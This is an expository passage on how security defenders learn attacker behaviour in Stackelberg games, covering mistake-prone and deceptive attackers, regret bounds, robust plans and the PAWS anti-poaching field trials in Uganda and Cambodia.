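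In some games the defender shouldn't experiment. Blum and colleagues describe one with a single patrol, where the defender loses a very large amount if an attack succeeds at site 1 and only 1 if it succeeds at site 2. The attacker is equally likely to value site 1 twice as much as site 2 or to value both the same. Covering site 1 with probability 3/5 would reveal in one round which kind he is, but the first kind would attack site 1 and succeed 40% of the time. When the loss at site 1 far exceeds the number of rounds left to play, the best policy is to cover site 1 with probability 2/3 in every round, even though the defender then never learns which kind of attacker he faces.

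Each trial must also last long enough for the attacker to notice the new plan. If he watches for 30 days before each attack, eleven trials take 330 days. Errors in what he sees make his responses less reliable.

### Learning from an attacker who makes mistakes

Bisection assumes an exact responder, so one mistake by the attacker can ruin it. An attacker who follows quantal response with λ = 0.76 attacks A about 9% of the time at c = 0.75. If he attacks A in the second trial, the defender never again tries a plan below 0.75. She will probably settle near 0.75, where he usually attacks B and she averages about −8.5.

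The attacker's mistakes can also help the defender if she records how often they happen. An exact responder attacks A at both c = 0.4 and c = 0.5, so she learns only that the switching point is above 0.5. An attacker with λ = 0.76 chooses A about 21 times as often as B at c = 0.4, and 4.6 times as often at c = 0.5. Adding 0.1 to c divides the ratio by 4.6, so she can infer that it reaches 1 at c = 0.6, the switching point, without trying a plan near it.

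*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves a general version of this. Suppose the leader has m actions and the follower has n possible responses. If she can see the full probabilities of his responses, she can recover his payoffs from m plans, however large n is. If she sees only his individual choices, the number she needs to observe grows roughly as m × log(mn), instead of exponentially. The result depends on the follower's mistakes having the assumed form.

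A defender who knows the payoffs and the form of the attacker's response can estimate λ from fairly little data. In the two-site game, if the true λ is 0.76, 100 attacks at c = 0.5 would typically narrow it to a range of about 0.5 to 1. Planning for either end of that range would lower her payoff by only about 0.1 per attack.

When the payoffs are also unknown, the defender can't learn the attacker's response from a single plan, however many attacks she records under it. De Nittis and Trovò describe a 2016 method by Haghtalab and colleagues that learns the attacker's behaviour from his responses to three plans. Counting the unknowns suggests why three are needed. If each site's attractiveness changes linearly with its coverage, eight sites have eight slopes and eight constants, but one constant can be set to 0 because only differences in attractiveness matter, which leaves 15 unknowns. Each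 plan yields seven independent ratios between attack frequencies, so two plans yield 14, which is one too few, and three yield 21. The plans must also differ enough, and every site must attract a reasonable share of attacks so that the defender doesn't have to wait too long to see one there.

A fitted model can also be badly wrong about what deters attackers. When researchers fitted SUQR to repeated poaching games with human players, the weight on coverage came out positive in every experiment, as if patrols attracted poachers, but the players were actually avoiding heavily guarded sites and choosing ones with low to moderate coverage. SHARP, the repeated-game method mentioned earlier, corrected this by allowing that players might underweight low and medium coverage and overweight high coverage. Players also tended to return to the kinds of site where they had succeeded, so data from earlier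 rounds can go out of date.

### When the attackers keep changing

A park may face a different poacher each week, with no stable mix of types to learn. The defender can then aim for *no regret*, which means that her average shortfall per round, compared with the best single plan she could have used throughout, shrinks towards 0. To do this, she can keep a weighted list of candidate plans and, each round, draw one with probability proportional to its weight. After the round, she lowers each plan's weight according to how badly it would have done against that attacker.

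The method needs a finite list of patrol plans. In 2015, Balcan and colleagues showed that the defender can limit this list to the corners of the regions in which every attacker type's response stays the same. For the exact attacker and the attacker fixed on B from the earlier regret example, the corners are c = 0, 0.6 and 1. The plan c = 1 is never best, so the defender needs to track only the other two.

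Blum and colleagues give the bounds for T rounds, n sites and k known attacker types, with the defender's payoffs between −1 and 1. Leaving out constant factors, her total regret is at most

- **√(T × n² × k × log(nk))** if she learns each attacker's type after the attack
- **T^(2/3) × n × k × (log(nk))^(1/3)** if she sees only which site he chose

For eight sites and five types, with the constants set to 1, the first bound guarantees an average shortfall below 0.1 only after about 118,000 rounds, and the second only after more than 200 million. Real performance may be much better than these worst-case bounds, but a park could not rely on the guarantee.

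More recent work lets the best plan depend on conditions that both sides can see, such as the season or how crowded a terminal is. *Regret Minimization in Stackelberg Games with Side Information* (2024) proved that no-regret learning is impossible if an adversary chooses both the conditions and the attackers. When either is random, it achieved regret of order T^(2/3) from responses alone. Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, reduced this to about √T, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Their method learns how common each attacker type is, or a similar summary of past attackers, instead of evaluating every plan separately.

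All these methods require the payoffs of every attacker type in advance. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, call this assumption unreasonable in practice. They show that without it, a leader who sees only responses must incur total regret of the order of 2^(2L) in some games, where L is the number of bits in each payoff. In these games, the leader gets a positive payoff only from a tiny region of plans, and every plan outside it draws the same responses, so the responses don't help her find it. This regret is about 65,000 for 8-bit payoffs and about 10¹⁹ for 32-bit payoffs.

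Bollini and colleagues' method brings the regret back down to about √T if the leader also learns each follower's type after the follower acts. It repeatedly discards plans that look clearly worse than the best, then halves the permitted error. A defender could therefore learn much more from arresting and identifying poachers than from counting snares.

### Sample bounds for the ε-robust plan

A defender can combine learning with a margin for error. In their 2023 paper on the ε-robust plan, Gan and colleagues suppose that she can choose any pair of actions, one for each player, and observe both players' payoffs with some random noise. She estimates every payoff to within θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then computes the robust plan for a tolerance of ε + 2θ. The extra 2θ covers her estimation errors, just as in the earlier conversion of payoff errors into a tolerance. With n responses, m leader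 actions and a permitted failure probability ι, each pair needs about

**ln(2mn/ι) / (2θ²)**

observations. Her result is then at least the guarantee for a tolerance of ε + 4θ, minus 2θ.

In the two-site game, θ = 0.05 corresponds to 0.6 points, and limiting the failure probability to 5% requires about 4,060 observations in all. For ε = 2, the theorem then guarantees her at least −1.68, compared with 0 if she knew the payoffs. More data improves this guarantee as long as ε is below the inducibility gap. Gan and colleagues show that once ε reaches the gap, for any number of observations there are games in which every method may fall short by half the payoff scale.

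This setting suits a simulator better than a real patrol, because a defender can't choose which site the attacker targets or observe the attacker's payoff. The paper leaves open how to learn the ε-robust plan from the attacker's responses alone.

### An attacker who lies about what he wants

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning can choose his responses to mislead her. In the two-site game, suppose he attacks B whenever c is above 0. The defender tries c = 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and sees an attack on B each time. She concludes that he will attack A only if she always protects B, so she sets c = 0. He then attacks the unguarded A and gets 6 every time, while she gets −2.

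His behaviour is consistent with real payoffs, for example 8 at A if it is unpatrolled and 7 if it is patrolled, and 10 and 8 at B. An attacker with those payoffs expects 8 − c at A and 8 + 2c at B, so he is indifferent at c = 0 and prefers B everywhere else. The defender cannot tell the liar from someone who really has these payoffs.

Lying lowers the attacker's score at first, because he has to attack B when A would be better for him. Over eight trials he gets about 41 points less than an honest attacker would. Once the defender settles on c = 0, he gains about 6 points a round and makes up the loss in seven rounds. The defender would have done better using c = 0.5 without learning.

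Two papers from 2019 show that this outcome is typical. Gan and colleagues and Nguyen and Xu (*Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*) prove that if each patrol can guard any one site and the attacker can imitate any payoffs, his best lie always leads the defender to her maximin plan, which she could have computed without observing any attacks. Both papers ignore what the attacker loses by lying during the learning period, which is reasonable if the learned plan stays in use for long enough.

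The proof depends on which pairs of plan and attacked site the attacker can produce by lying. The defender will accept a plan only if her payoff from an attack on that site is at least as high as from an attack on any other site she guards. Otherwise she would move coverage to it from a site where her payoff is higher. In the two-site game, this prevents the attacker from making her leave B unguarded and then attacking it. Within this limit, he wants as little coverage as possible at the site he attacks, which also minimises the defender's payoff there. That payoff is lowest when she has equalised her payoffs at her worst sites, as in the maximin plan.

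When the maximin plan gives every site some coverage, the attacker can just pretend that the game is zero-sum. If the plan leaves his chosen site unguarded, as it does site A, he must also adjust his pretended payoffs there so that attacking it looks like a best response. Nguyen and Xu give a three-site example in which the site an honest attacker chooses is patrolled a third of the time. By lying, he gets the defender to leave that site unguarded, which raises his payoff from 1/3 to 1 and lowers the defender's from 1/3 to 0.

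The maximin result doesn't extend to leader–follower games in general, but a follower can still gain by lying in them. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that a follower can compute his best false payoffs in polynomial time. In a zero-sum security game, however, the attacker gains nothing by lying.

### Making the lie less profitable

The defender's simplest protection is to limit which lies she will believe. If she knows that an unpatrolled B is worth between 2 and 8 to the attacker, and knows his other payoffs, the most he can do is pretend it is worth 8. She then learns a switching point of 0.5 and gets 0, essentially what the payoff-range plan guarantees her. More generally, a liar who keeps to the payoff ranges behaves like an attacker whose true payoffs lie within them, and her best plan against that attacker gives her at least the worst-case guarantee.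 Apart from any losses during the trials, learning within reliable ranges therefore can't leave her worse off than planning for the worst case.

The defender can also change how she uses what she learns. Gan and colleagues have her commit in advance to a *policy*, which assigns a plan to each set of payoffs she might infer. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) takes the same approach to leader–follower games in general.

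In the two-site game, for instance, the defender could announce that if she learns a switching point of 0, she will use c = 0.001 instead of 0. An attacker who keeps up the lie must then attack B, where he gets about −6, so he does better to be honest and get about 0. But some attackers may really have the payoffs that the liar pretends to have. They also attack B, which gives her −8 instead of −2, so the policy helps her only if they make up less than two-sevenths of all attackers.

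Gan and colleagues choose the policy that maximises the defender's worst-case share, across attacker types, of what she would get from an honest attacker. They can compute this policy in polynomial time when the list of types is finite. They also propose a rule of thumb for when the list is unknown. If several sites are tied as best for the attacker type she has inferred, the defender randomly chooses which to make slightly more attractive, favouring those that are better for her. An attacker who lies about his type then can't be sure of getting to attack the site he wants.

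In the simulated games with 100 random attacker types, the defender lost very little by ignoring the possibility that attackers might lie. She lost a lot when the list always included the zero-sum type, which wants exactly what hurts her most. In those games, the best policy sometimes did almost as well as she would have done against honest attackers. How much protection she needs against lies therefore depends largely on whether an attacker could plausibly claim to be the zero-sum type.

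An attacker may also vary his deception over time. *The Art of Manipulation* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022) studies attacks that mislead the defender over several rounds of learning. But *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) finds that, on average over the possible types, a leader can still gain by learning from a follower who takes the whole future into account.

### Field trials in wildlife parks

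The best-known field trials of learning from past attacks come from PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, which predicts where poachers will set snares and suggests patrol routes. *Taking It for a Test Drive* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues, 2017) reports a five-month controlled trial in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. Rangers walked about 450 kilometres through areas where the model predicted either a lot of snaring or little, and they found more snares and snared animals in the areas with high predictions.

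*Stay Ahead of Poachers*, a 2020 paper by Xu, Gholami and colleagues, reported further field tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, again with promising predictions. It also used the model's uncertainty to make patrol plans more robust, and estimated from historical data that this would increase snare detections by 30% on average. The field tests checked the predictions but did not compare robust plans with ordinary ones.

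A good prediction helps rangers find and remove snares, but it doesn't show how poachers will respond once the patrols move. Records of past poaching are also biased, because rangers find snares only where they go. Suppose poachers in the two-site game attacked A and B equally often, and rangers found snares in proportion to coverage. At c = 0.6, 60% of the recorded snares would be at A, and a defender who didn't correct for coverage would conclude that poachers preferred the site she guarded more.
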